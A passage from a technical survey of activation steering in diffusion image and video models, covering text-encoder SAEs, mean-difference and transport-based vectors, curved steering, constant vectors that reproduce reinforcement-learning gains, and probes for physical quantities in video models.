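Researchers can apply language-model steering to an image generator in two ways. They can steer the text encoder, which is a language network, and see how the picture changes, or they can use the same method inside the image network. Success with the text encoder is weak evidence that steering will work in the image network, because changing the encoding is much like changing the prompt, and the image network responds to it as it would to other text.

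### An SAE for the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on layer 10 of the 12-layer text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It has 3,072 features and keeps the 32 strongest at each token during training. To steer, they describe the concept in a short prompt C, such as "violence, blood", and add its features to the activations x of the user's prompt:

x′ = x + W_dec·(λ·ENC(x_C))

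Here x_C is the text encoder's activation for C, and ENC gives the feature strengths. A positive λ adds the concept and a negative λ removes it.

Their main test was removing nudity from images generated with I2P, a set of 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Steering with λ = −0.5 cut the share of images in which a detector found nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only from 31.3 to 30.8. When 22 people compared harmless images made with and without steering, they chose each version almost equally often. Steering earlier in the encoder worked less well, and at layer 4 the detector still flagged 3.85% of images. This fits the Diffusion Lens finding that the encoder builds up concepts gradually.

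The SAE was trained on the I2P prompts, so results on other prompts are more informative. On four sets of adversarial prompts, written to get past safety measures, steering reduced the average rate of nudity from 87% to 4.3%. Violence was harder to remove. With steering, a detector flagged 43.7% of images from adversarial prompts for violence, compared with 99.6% without it.

It is less clear whether the SAE is necessary. When steering, Kim and Ghadiyaram drop the rule that keeps only the 32 strongest features, because it discards useful information. They therefore add a mixture of all the features that the concept prompt activates, which may be close to that prompt's own encoding. Dictionary size also made little difference. The share of I2P images flagged stayed between 0.36% and 0.53% for dictionaries of 3,072 to 49,152 features. Their comparison with other methods doesn't include subtracting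 the concept prompt's encoding directly, so it shows that steering the text encoder works, but not that individual features are the reason.

### Sliders from averaged words

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, use no SAE. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a person with a "smiling" or a "neutral" expression. The steering vector is a mean difference at the text encoder's output:

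s = average E("smiling") − average E("neutral")

E(p)′ = E(p) + α·s/‖s‖

E("smiling") is the encoding of that word within its sentence. Averaging only over the contrasting words and balancing the pairs help keep other properties out of the vector. When the pairs for age contrasted young women with old men, the vector changed gender as well as age.

The language model also selects which words in the user's prompt receive the vector. To add a smile, it selects "man" in "a man" and "sad" in "a sad man". The table shows the effect of this choice in FLUX.1 dev. Edit success is the rise in a vision-language model's score for the desired attribute, and image change is the visual distance from the unedited picture.

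| Words that receive the vector | Edit success | Image change |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Words chosen by the language model | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All tokens | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Steering the chosen words keeps most of the effect and avoids much of the unwanted change. It also did about as well as Concept Sliders, which scored 0.36 with an image change of 0.23. But Ekin and Gandelsman's program generates about 14 images per prompt to find a usable range for α, while Concept Sliders ran with a fixed maximum strength.

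The method scored 0.63 with Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits existing pictures. This score may reflect the model more than the vector, because in this setup the model makes the full edit from a written instruction and the vector then weakens it.

To measure smoothness, Ekin and Gandelsman generate six images at evenly spaced strengths. For each of the five intervals, they calculate its share p of the total change in the attribute and its share q of the total visual change:

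MID = ½·Σ|p − q|

The best possible MID score is 0. Their vectors scored 0.39 on FLUX.1 dev and Concept Sliders scored 0.41. But MID measures whether the attribute and the picture change together, so a slider can get a perfect score without being gradual. For example, if hair stays straight for four intervals and turns curly in the fifth, both lists of shares are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and MID is 0.

A concept can also have more than one usable direction. SAEdit finds its vectors with an SAE trained on text encodings. Ekin and Gandelsman compared SAEdit's vectors for "smile" and "anime" with their own and found them almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.03 and −0.01. SAEdit's edits were weaker, with an average success of 0.18, but the comparison is still evidence that a vector that adds a smile need not be the model's only "smile" direction.

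### What the text side cannot reach

A vector in the text encoder changes the encoding that the image network receives, so it works only if the image network can draw what the encoding describes. In one of Ekin and Gandelsman's examples, the generator draws five fingers whether the prompt specifies five or six, so moving from one encoding to the other doesn't add a finger. FLUX's image network draws stop signs red even when the prompt contains the word "white", so a text-encoder vector would probably have a similar problem there.

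Text positions also correspond to words rather than places in the image. A vector applied to the word "man" can change the man without changing the dog next to him, but it can't directly select the left half of the picture or one of two identical men. Kim and Ghadiyaram suggest that future work steer visual representations so that users can select a region.

Timing also limits this kind of steering. The text encoding enters the network at every denoising step, and a strong vector in the early steps can change the whole layout. For local edits in FLUX.1 dev, Ekin and Gandelsman therefore increase the vector's strength steadily from the first step to the last. But Mazur and colleagues found that the text stream's influence in FLUX falls quickly as the noise disappears, so this schedule makes the vector strongest when the text has less effect.

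### Mean differences in cross-attention

The second sense of carrying over starts from the same mean-difference recipe but applies it to activations in the image network. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, use the outputs of cross-attention, where information from the prompt enters the image positions. They generate images from pairs of prompts with and without a concept. For each layer and denoising step, they average the outputs c over all image positions and subtract:

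v = mean(c with the concept) − mean(c without it)

After rescaling v to length 1, they remove the concept separately at each position:

c′ = c − β·max(v·c, 0)·v

The dot product v·c estimates how much of the concept is present at that position. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (5, 5), the dot product is 7, and with β = 1 the new output is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. At another position with c = (2, −1), the dot product is 0.4, so the output hardly changes. Subtracting 7·v at both positions would have pushed the second output far in the direction opposite to v.

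The dot products also indicate where the concept will appear in the image. In Stable Diffusion XL, dot products with the vector for Snoopy, the cartoon dog, were high at the first denoising step in the places where Snoopy later appeared. They were low everywhere when the prompt asked for Pikachu or an ordinary dog. Gaintseva and colleagues report that CASteer erased characters, nudity and violence better than earlier methods while preserving unrelated content. *EquiSteer* (2026) uses the same kind of vector to reduce bias in generated images.

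*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) instead takes the vector from a linear probe for each layer and step, and adds it only to the prompted run of classifier-free guidance. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) relates constant vectors to the effect of further training.

### Moving the whole distribution

Adding a mean difference shifts every activation by the same amount, which can be wrong if activations vary more without the concept than with it. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement.

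They treat each number in the activation separately. They sort its values a from the source examples and its values b from the target examples, pair them in order, and fit a straight line:

T(a) = ω·a + β

where ω and β minimise Σ(bᵢ − ω·aᵢ − β)². Suppose the source values are 0, 2 and 4 and the target values are 5, 6 and 7. The mean difference is 4, so ordinary steering gives 4, 6 and 8, which is too widely spread. The fitted line has ω = 0.5 and β = 5, and gives exactly 5, 6 and 7. If ω is 1, the method reduces to adding the mean difference.

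A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far to move:

a′ = (1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a)

At λ = 1, the activations approximately match the target distribution, so the user doesn't have to guess the largest usable strength. When suppressing a concept, the method also leaves values unchanged if they fall outside the range seen in the source examples. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order, because changing one layer changes the inputs to the next.

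They applied the same method to language models and image generators, and reported that it could adjust the strength of a style in images and suppress unwanted concepts. Treating each activation value separately reduces the computation needed, but ignores how the values vary together. The method also assumes that a single linear function is enough for each value, which may fail if the activations form several separate groups.

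The right change may also depend on the prompt. In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) trained a small add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that calculates a different change for each prompt. A single fixed direction taken from those changes produced about 69% of the add-on's shift towards the style when both preserved the content equally well.

### SHIFT and the text stream in FLUX

FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so CASteer's choice of layer doesn't transfer directly. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) instead steers the text stream at the output of the 19 blocks that process text and image with separate weights. Like steering in the text encoder, this changes text positions, but it does so inside the image network, after those positions have exchanged information with the image.

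For each block and text position j, they average the difference over pairs of prompts with and without the concept, then subtract the resulting direction during generation:

Δⱼ = average of (Xⱼ with the concept − Xⱼ without it)

X′ⱼ = Xⱼ − α·Δⱼ/‖Δⱼ‖

Konovalova and colleagues used 20 pairs for a character such as Snoopy and 135 for nudity. The strength α depends on how similar the prompt is to the concept and on a linear classifier's estimate of whether the concept is still present. They also change the separate summary of the prompt that FLUX uses to rescale its blocks.

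They argue for steering a block's output X + R instead of its update R alone. Replacing only the update in a run without the concept gives X⁻ + R⁺, while a run with the concept would give X⁺ + R⁺, so the difference X⁺ − X⁻ from earlier blocks is missing. This argument is strongest when only one block is steered, because steering the updates of all earlier blocks as well would supply much of that difference. Steering the outputs suppressed nudity about as well as steering the attention results, and it reduced image quality less.

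In FLUX.1 schnell, SHIFT lowered the CLIP similarity between images and "Snoopy" from 28.0 to 14.4. Similarity for five other subjects, including Mickey Mouse and ordinary dogs, fell by at most 1.3 points. The similarity to "Snoopy" also fell, from 24.6 to 17.0, when the prompt said "Charlie Brown's dog" instead of naming the character.

The table shows where and when steering was effective at a lower strength and with no adjustment for the prompt. Lower numbers mean less of Snoopy remains.

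| Intervention in FLUX.1 schnell | Similarity to "Snoopy" |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| Prompt summary only | 26.5 |
| Blocks 0 to 6, all four steps | 21.7 |
| Blocks 6 to 12, all four steps | 24.9 |
| Blocks 12 to 18, all four steps | 26.2 |
| All 19 blocks, first two steps | 18.8 |
| All 19 blocks, last two steps | 26.5 |
| All 19 blocks, all four steps | 18.7 |

Steering in the last two steps did no better than changing the prompt summary alone. This result agrees with Mazur and colleagues' attribution graphs and explains why vectors from the first step worked as well as separate vectors for each step. The directions change later, but by then the text stream has little effect on the image.

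The vectors also transferred between related models. On I2P, the nudity detector found 605 exposed body parts in images from FLUX.1 dev. The count fell to 152 with dev's own vectors and to 156 with vectors from the faster FLUX.1 schnell. In schnell, SHIFT reduced the count from 612 to 105, while the best competing method reduced it to 342. However, 412 of the original 612 detections were in a category that includes feet, armpits and bellies. Detections of exposed breasts and genitals still fell from 200 to 34.

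### How specific SHIFT's vectors are

Small details were much harder to remove than a whole character. Konovalova and colleagues tried to remove glasses, hats and smiles, which appeared in an average of 85% of unsteered images and still appeared in 49% at the highest steering strength. The visual change outside the object, measured with LPIPS, rose from 0.27 at the lowest strength to 0.54 at the highest. The vector acts on the text stream, so it has no mask that could protect the rest of the face or the background.

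The vectors for harmful content are also less specific than their names suggest. Six of them, for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm, had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. They may all point in a general "inappropriate" direction. Part of the similarity could also come from the training data, because every category used the same 135 base prompts with a different word or phrase at the end.

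Konovalova and colleagues got very different results depending on how they calculated the vector. When they steered attention outputs, using a separate mean difference for each text position lowered the similarity to "Snoopy" from 28.3 to 15.9. Averaging over positions lowered it only to 22.8, and using the direction from a linear classifier lowered it only to 23.9. AxBench likewise found that a linear classifier's direction can detect a concept well but steer a language model poorly.

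### Concepts that follow a curve

Most of these methods compare only two conditions, with and without the concept. This is enough for removing Snoopy, but a slider from straight to coily hair should also pass through wavy hair. Butt and colleagues found with their five stages of hair that FLUX.1's activations for the intermediate stages don't lie on the straight line between the two ends. Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve.

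They fitted the curve to the update from block 18, the last block with separate weights for text and image, at positions across the image. Removing this update everywhere made the attribute disappear, and later blocks didn't restore it.

KANSteer learns two functions. The first, e, converts an activation x into a single number that gives its place along the concept. The second, γ, converts that number back into a point in activation space. Training makes the differences along the curve match the observed differences between stages and penalises stages in the wrong order. To move by an amount α, the method adds:

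x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + z·w, where z = e(x), and the added part becomes

(c + (z + α)·w) − (c + z·w) = α·w

which is an ordinary steering vector. On a bent curve, the direction depends on the starting point. Suppose three stages lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The line from the first to the last passes through (1, 0) and misses the middle stage. A curve can take the first step in the direction (1, 1) and the second in the direction (1, −1).

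The table compares the two methods. Directional CLIP measures how well the change in the image matches the change in the text, so higher is better. FID measures how different the steered images are, as a group, from images generated directly from the prompts for each stage, so lower is better.

| Model and fitting | Directional CLIP, line | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, line | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
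| FLUX.1 schnell, one step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, four steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, fitted on the first three stages only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curve on one-step images and reused it unchanged in the four-step version and in FLUX.1 dev. On average, the curve also changed the image slightly less than the straight direction did, so its better scores don't come from larger changes to the image. The advantage varied by concept. In one-step images of an oak tree in different seasons, the straight direction had the higher directional CLIP for summer and autumn, and the curve did better only for the two winter stages.

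The bend is real but moderate. Butt and colleagues scored how far each intermediate stage lies off the line, from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). Most scores were above 0.7, and they conclude that at most 30% of the change lies along the line. But if the score is a ratio of lengths, a score of 0.7 means the part along the line is about 0.71 of the total length, because 0.7² + 0.71² is about 1. The best straight line accounted for about 75% of the variation in the fitted curve for hair curliness and 86% for facial expression, so a better-chosen line might recover some of the curve's advantage. The curve also failed to explain 47% of the variation between stages in new activations.

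### Weekdays, character counts and wavy hair

Language models also represent some concepts along curves. Butt and colleagues cite earlier work in which the seven weekdays form a circle and counts of characters follow a curve. Each weekday is easy to identify, but no single vector moves every day to the next. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Thursday to Friday points about 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday, so adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday would move it in nearly the opposite direction from Friday.

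An inexact move matters less for weekdays in a language model than for hair in an image. A language model mostly has no states between two neighbouring weekdays, so an inexact move can still end up closest to the right day. Hair has many degrees of curl between straight and coily, and a user can see if the slider skips them.

The strength of the image result as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis depends on what the prompts measure. Butt and colleagues define "wavy" as whatever the model produces for that word, so the activations may contain something specific to the word as well as a degree of curl. Three points in a space with 3,072 dimensions will also rarely lie exactly on a line, so the size of the deviation matters more than its existence. Some of the sequences also aren't simple scales. A chrysalis is a distinct stage rather than a point on a scale from caterpillar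 to butterfly, and the seasons form a cycle.

The scores rely on the same prompts. Directional CLIP compares each image with the wording for its stage, and FID compares the steered images with those the prompts produce. A straight direction could move evenly from straight to coily hair through states that the prompts don't describe, and still score poorly. The abrupt switch that the straight direction causes in the example images provides some independent evidence. The curve also did better when it was fitted to only three stages, leaving out the last two, although its average score includes the three used for fitting. People could judge the order and spacing of the images without knowing the prompts, which would test whether the curve follows the visible attribute or the words used to define it.

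## Reproducing reinforcement learning with constant vectors

The steering vectors described so far each change one thing, such as a smile or a cartoon character. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues tried to use vectors to reproduce the whole improvement that an image or video model gets from reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning adds

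In reinforcement learning, a model generates images, a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each prompt, their method generates a group of images and compares each image's reward R with the rest of the group:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

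Training makes images with a positive A more likely and images with a negative A less likely. The method also adds randomness at each denoising step so that the model tries more alternatives.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three rewards. To score legible text, they count the character edits needed to correct it, divide by the number of characters requested, and subtract the result from 1. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" therefore scores 0.75. Training raised the average from 59% to 92%. For composition, an object detector checks the number, colours and positions of objects, and accuracy on the GenEval benchmark rose from 63% to 95%. For appearance, they used PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images, and the average score rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

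A higher reward doesn't always mean better images, so Liu and colleagues penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the composition model still reached 95%, but a separate image quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77. The PickScore model trained without it kept its image quality but produced nearly identical images from different seeds.

One would expect these improvements to need changes that depend on the prompt, since each prompt asks for different words or objects. Updating the weights allows this. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W, then after training it computes

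(W + ΔW)·z = W·z + ΔW·z

The added part, ΔW·z, is different for every z. A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the input.

### Fitting constants to a tuned model

Meral and colleagues froze the original model and added a steering vector to the output of each block. The vectors are the same for every prompt, position and seed, and differ only between blocks, between the text and image streams, between the two runs of classifier-free guidance, and between the first and second halves of the denoising steps. The guidance runs have separate vectors because the effects of a shared one would partly cancel.

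Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 block outputs in the image stream and 23 in the text stream, each with 1,536 numbers per position:

(24 + 23) × 2 guidance runs × 2 halves = 188 vectors

188 × 1,536 = 288,768 numbers

The weight update from reinforcement learning has 18.8 million, about 65 times as many.

To fit the vectors, Meral and colleagues generated images with the tuned model and mixed them with noise again. Both models then predicted the direction u from the same noisy mixture, and training adjusted only the vectors to minimise

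L = average of ‖u_steered − u_tuned‖²

This loss doesn't include the reward. The researchers use the reward only afterwards, to measure how much of the tuned model's reward gain the vectors recover on images generated from test prompts. The table also includes vectors made by simple averaging, described below.

| Original model | Reward | Gain recovered, averaged vectors | Gain recovered, fitted vectors |
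|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore, no drift penalty | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Composition (GenEval) | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1 dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | Preference score (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B (video) | Preference score (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
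| Wan2.2-5B (video) | Visual puzzles, scored by rules | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The vectors also worked on hard prompts. When the original model had failed a composition prompt with three seeds, it succeeded with a fourth only 14.9% of the time. On these prompts, the vectors recovered 97.7% of the tuned model's 64-percentage-point gain. The original model wrote the requested words exactly right in 21.4% of images, compared with 62.9% for the tuned model and 60.2% for the steered model.

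There is less evidence for video. Meral and colleagues evaluated six public video models trained with reinforcement learning, and only two clearly improved on the measured reward. The puzzle model's gain was small, so the 89.8% has a wide 95% interval, from 76% to 106%. The Wan2.1 vectors could exceed 100% because they are fitted to match the tuned model's output, and the remaining mismatch can raise or lower the reward. In other experiments, a uniform vector failed to redirect motion, so constants don't control everything in a video.

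### Why averaging misses legible text

The averaged vectors come from the mean-difference method, applied to two models instead of two sets of prompts. Both models process the same noisy images, and each vector is the average difference between their block outputs.

For PickScore, the averaged vectors point in roughly the right direction but are too short. Lengthening them to match the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For legible text, the averaged vectors point in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues split the fitted vectors into a part along the averaged vectors and a part perpendicular to them, the perpendicular part kept 96% of the gain.

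A likely reason is that the changes for different words cancel out. Suppose the tuned model changes an activation by (4, 1) for one prompt and by (−4, 1) for another. The average, (0, 1), contains only what the two changes share, which may have little to do with spelling. In a related test, Meral and colleagues averaged the change that the weight update makes at each block. Adding this average removed 63% of the squared difference between the outputs of the original and PickScore models, but only 31% for the text model. Fitting avoids the problem because it selects a vector for its effect after passing through the rest of the network, even if the tuned model never makes that change itself.

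In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) also use an average to turn weight updates in language models into steering vectors. They calculate how each layer's activation starts to change as a weight update is gradually switched on, and average this over a dataset. They adjust the combined weight updates so that this change varies less between inputs, which should make the average more representative.

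### What the fitted vectors capture

A constant vector can imitate part of almost any weight change, so Meral and colleagues also fitted vectors to models with random weight changes of a similar size. These vectors removed 44% and 33% of the loss for two random changes, compared with 87% and 69% for the corresponding PickScore and text models. How well the vectors work therefore depends partly on how reinforcement learning changes the weights.

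Simpler constant changes did much worse than the fitted vectors. The vectors raised the text reward by 0.324, while adding "with clear, legible text" to the prompt raised it by only 0.011 and stronger guidance raised it by at most 0.040. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) had introduced a similar method that fits a single token added to the prompt. In Meral and colleagues' tests, such a token recovered 7% to 32% of the gains.

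They also fitted a small weight update (LoRA) with as many parameters as the vectors. Although its effect can depend on the input, it showed no clear advantage over the vectors on the image models, and on Wan2.1 it recovered only 69.7%. A LoRA with 18.8 million parameters did slightly better than the vectors on PickScore, gaining 1.57 points compared with 1.47.

The vectors also reproduced side effects of the tuning. The tuned PickScore model's images had 55% of the original model's colour variation and 52% of its diversity between seeds, and the steered model's figures were almost the same. The text vectors recovered 94% of the reward gain, but on new noisy images they closed only 69% of the squared difference between the outputs of the original and tuned models.

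The vectors also aren't named concepts like the features in a dictionary. Two fits for legible text, one starting from zero and the other from the averaged vectors, achieved nearly the same gain, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. Evidently there is no single "legible text" direction, and we can't tell what the vectors represent just because they produce a good result.

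Constant vectors worked less well for teaching a model something new. DreamBooth is a supervised training method that teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. For six fictional people, fitted vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. Images made with the vectors often had the right general appearance but showed a different person.

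### Training the vectors directly

The fitted vectors copy a solution that reinforcement learning has already found. Meral and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could find a solution using only constant vectors. They started the vectors at zero and trained them with Flow-GRPO, keeping every weight of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium frozen. The vectors reached 103.6% of the tuned model's gain for PickScore and 104.6% for legible text. For these two rewards, constant vectors can therefore match the tuned model's full gain, even though the fitted vectors fell short of it.

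The PickScore comparison is with the model trained with the drift penalty. The vectors gained about 1.6 points, slightly less than the 1.69 points gained by the model trained without that penalty. In a study with 25 raters and 50 prompts, people also preferred images from the trained vectors over the original model's in 62% of PickScore comparisons and 65% of text comparisons, counting ties as half. They preferred the vectors' images over the tuned models' in 52% of comparisons for both PickScore and text.

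### How one vector has different effects

The vector contains no information about the prompt, but the frozen network does. Let m be the share of an image position's joint attention that goes to the text. If the same vector δ shifts every text key, the share changes to m′:

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q·δ / √d)

Here q is the query of the image position and d is its dimension. Suppose two positions each give 20% of their attention to the text. If q·δ/√d is 2 for a position on a blank sign, its share rises to 65%. If it is −1 for a position in the sky, its share falls to 8%. The position on the sign takes in more information from the prompt, so the same δ can help the model write different words in different images.

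The formula simplifies Stable Diffusion 3.5, where normalisation makes the shift differ between text positions. But it implies that a constant added only to the input of the keys should have no effect in Wan2.1, which uses cross-attention. Image positions there attend only to the text, so a shift shared by all keys changes all of a position's attention scores equally and cancels out. As predicted, this constant recovered none of the preference gain, while a constant added to the whole text input of each cross-attention layer recovered about 108% of it.

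### Tracing the route through the text

To find out how the change reaches the image in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Meral and colleagues ran the original and steered models side by side on the same noisy image. They replaced the steered model's keys and values on one route through attention with the original model's, leaving everything else unchanged. They did the same with the tuned models. The table shows how much of each gain remained.

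| Replaced route | Text, vectors | Text, tuned model | PickScore, vectors | PickScore, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What image positions read from text | 20.5% | 26.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |
| What text positions read from text | 93.6% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |

In both the steered and tuned models, most of the gain therefore depends on the information that image positions receive from the text. Replacing the information that text positions receive from the image preserved at least 84% of every gain. For PickScore, the text positions also need to exchange information with each other first.

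The tuned text model kept 95.2% of its gain when its image positions read keys and values from the original model with the text vectors added, but 44.0% when the PickScore vectors were added instead. This is stronger evidence that the vectors and the weight update make a similar change.

A small subset of the vectors also produces much of the effect. Meral and colleagues fitted only the 23 text-stream vectors, and only for the prompted run and the first half of the steps. These 35,328 numbers recovered 89.5% of the gain for legible text and 73.7% for PickScore. This agrees with Mazur and colleagues' finding that the text stream matters most in the early steps. But vectors in the image stream alone can also recover most of the gain, perhaps because joint attention carries their effect into the text stream.

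### Similar results in language models

Researchers had already found that adding constant vectors to a language model can reproduce much of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with a reward for correct answers to maths problems. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as with full training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 29.3% to 79.9%, less than with full training (86.5%) or a LoRA (85.4%). *Label-free steering* (2026) describes training vectors with about 100,000 numbers in total without correct answers, using the model's own majority answer as the reward.

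The mechanism may differ, however. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the answer start with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector one layer earlier worked mostly through the MLP and barely changed which positions attended to each other. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, by contrast, the effect has to pass through attention to get from the text to the image.

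In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) varied the steering with the input. They used signals from the trained model to decide when to add a vector for a particular kind of reasoning, such as checking a result. This recovered about 76% of the gain in models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% in models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The difference resembles the one between reinforcement learning and DreamBooth, although constant vectors still recovered most of the effect of DreamBooth training.

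Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers an image model towards things it can already do. They leave open the alternative that current training methods can't teach more complex, prompt-dependent changes, even where these would help. All eight tuned models used policy-gradient methods. Training on preference pairs, or by passing the reward's gradient back through the generator, might change the model in ways that constant vectors can't reproduce.

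## Speed, direction and gravity inside video models

The vectors that reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning are the same at every position of a video. Motion is a harder test for such a vector, because a rolling ball is in a different place in each frame. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a video model's activations contain quantities such as speed, using simulated balls whose exact motion they knew.

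### Three scenes with known physics

They rendered 200 videos of each of three scenes. In the first, a ball rolls across a floor at constant speed, seen from above. In the second, two balls collide and bounce apart without losing energy. In the third, a ball flies under gravity that varies between videos. The gravity is at most 0.26 m/s², far below Earth's 9.81 m/s², so that the ball stays in the air for the whole 3.4-second clip.

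Kneifl and colleagues used versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 that generate video from a given first frame. They mixed each video with noise at six levels, from t = 0.99 (almost only noise) to t = 0.14. They then ran the network once, with the clean first frame and an empty prompt, and recorded the activations.

Their probes are ridge regressions, which choose the weights w and constant b that minimise

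Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the true value, such as the ball's speed, and h is the average activation over a chosen set of positions. The second term keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, since h has thousands of numbers and there are only 200 videos. The score on held-out videos is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

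As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, which consists of the noisy latent and the clean first frame.

### Reading the motion at the ball

The table gives R² at t = 0.5, averaged over ten blocks. Each cell lists the scores from activations around the ball, activations over the whole grid, and the input around the ball, in that order.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
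|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, rolling | 0.98 / 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.64 / 0.78 |
| Direction, rolling (x component) | 0.99 / 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.53 / 0.88 |
| Gravity, projectile | 0.92 / 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.17 / 0.30 |
| Launch angle, projectile | 0.95 / 0.61 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.71 / 0.18 |
| Total momentum, collision | 0.74 / 0.82 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.90 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.64 / 0.59 |

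At t = 0.99, the input probes did no better than chance for every quantity, while the activations of Wan and CogVideoX already gave accurate values for the rolling ball's speed and direction. Open-Sora's activations did so only with a much cleaner input. With less noise, the input probes matched the activations on speed and direction, but never on gravity and launch angle, where the activations were still ahead by 0.40 to 0.69 at the lowest noise level.

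The positions around the ball make up only 1 to 2% of the grid, but they gave better results than the whole grid for speed, direction, gravity and launch angle. Total momentum was an exception, perhaps because it depends on both balls.

One weakness of this readout is that it uses positions along the ball's true path, which the simulator supplies. Activations can carry information about their own location, so the choice of positions may reveal where the ball is going. To test this, Kneifl and colleagues also read activations along a mirror image of the path, away from the ball. These contained some information about direction, but substantially less than activations on the ball. The whole-grid scores avoid this problem. They are good for speed and direction but low for gravity, so the gravity result depends on knowing where the ball is.

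Gravity is also the best evidence that the network combines information from different frames, because a single picture can't show how quickly a ball's speed is changing. Predicting gravity from one noise-free latent frame gave an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, even though a latent frame covers about four video frames. Predicting it from the activations around the ball at a single latent frame gave 0.41 to 0.81, so attention must have brought information from other frames to the ball's positions.

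In the collision videos, activations from frames before the impact also contained information about a ball's speed after it. Their scores were 80% as high as those of activations from after the impact in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. Attention covers the whole clip and the later frames were part of the input, so this information could have come from those frames rather than from predicting the collision.

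### A different floor, object or camera

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the probes relied on details of one scene, such as the wooden floor, by applying them to videos with a checkerboard floor, a rolling can instead of a ball, an oblique camera angle, or five colliding balls instead of two.

Used unchanged, the probes often failed badly, with a median R² of 0.16. But their predictions still rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.90. For example, Wan's speed probe had an R² of −2.27 on the rolling can and a correlation of 0.97. It had put the cans in nearly the right order of speed, but on the wrong scale. The researchers corrected this by fitting only a scale a and an offset b on ten videos from the new scene:

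prediction = a·(w·h) + b

This correction leaves the direction of w unchanged. With it, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 for both in the original scenes. For Open-Sora, it fell from 0.84 to 0.30. On the checkerboard floor, Open-Sora's speed probe scored 0.06. A high score in one scene is weak evidence that a model represents speed the same way in other scenes.

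Probes that read the whole grid transferred well only to the rolling can, where the background and the number of objects stayed the same. With a new floor, a new camera or more balls, their median score was below 0.1 even after correction.

### Making a ball roll the other way

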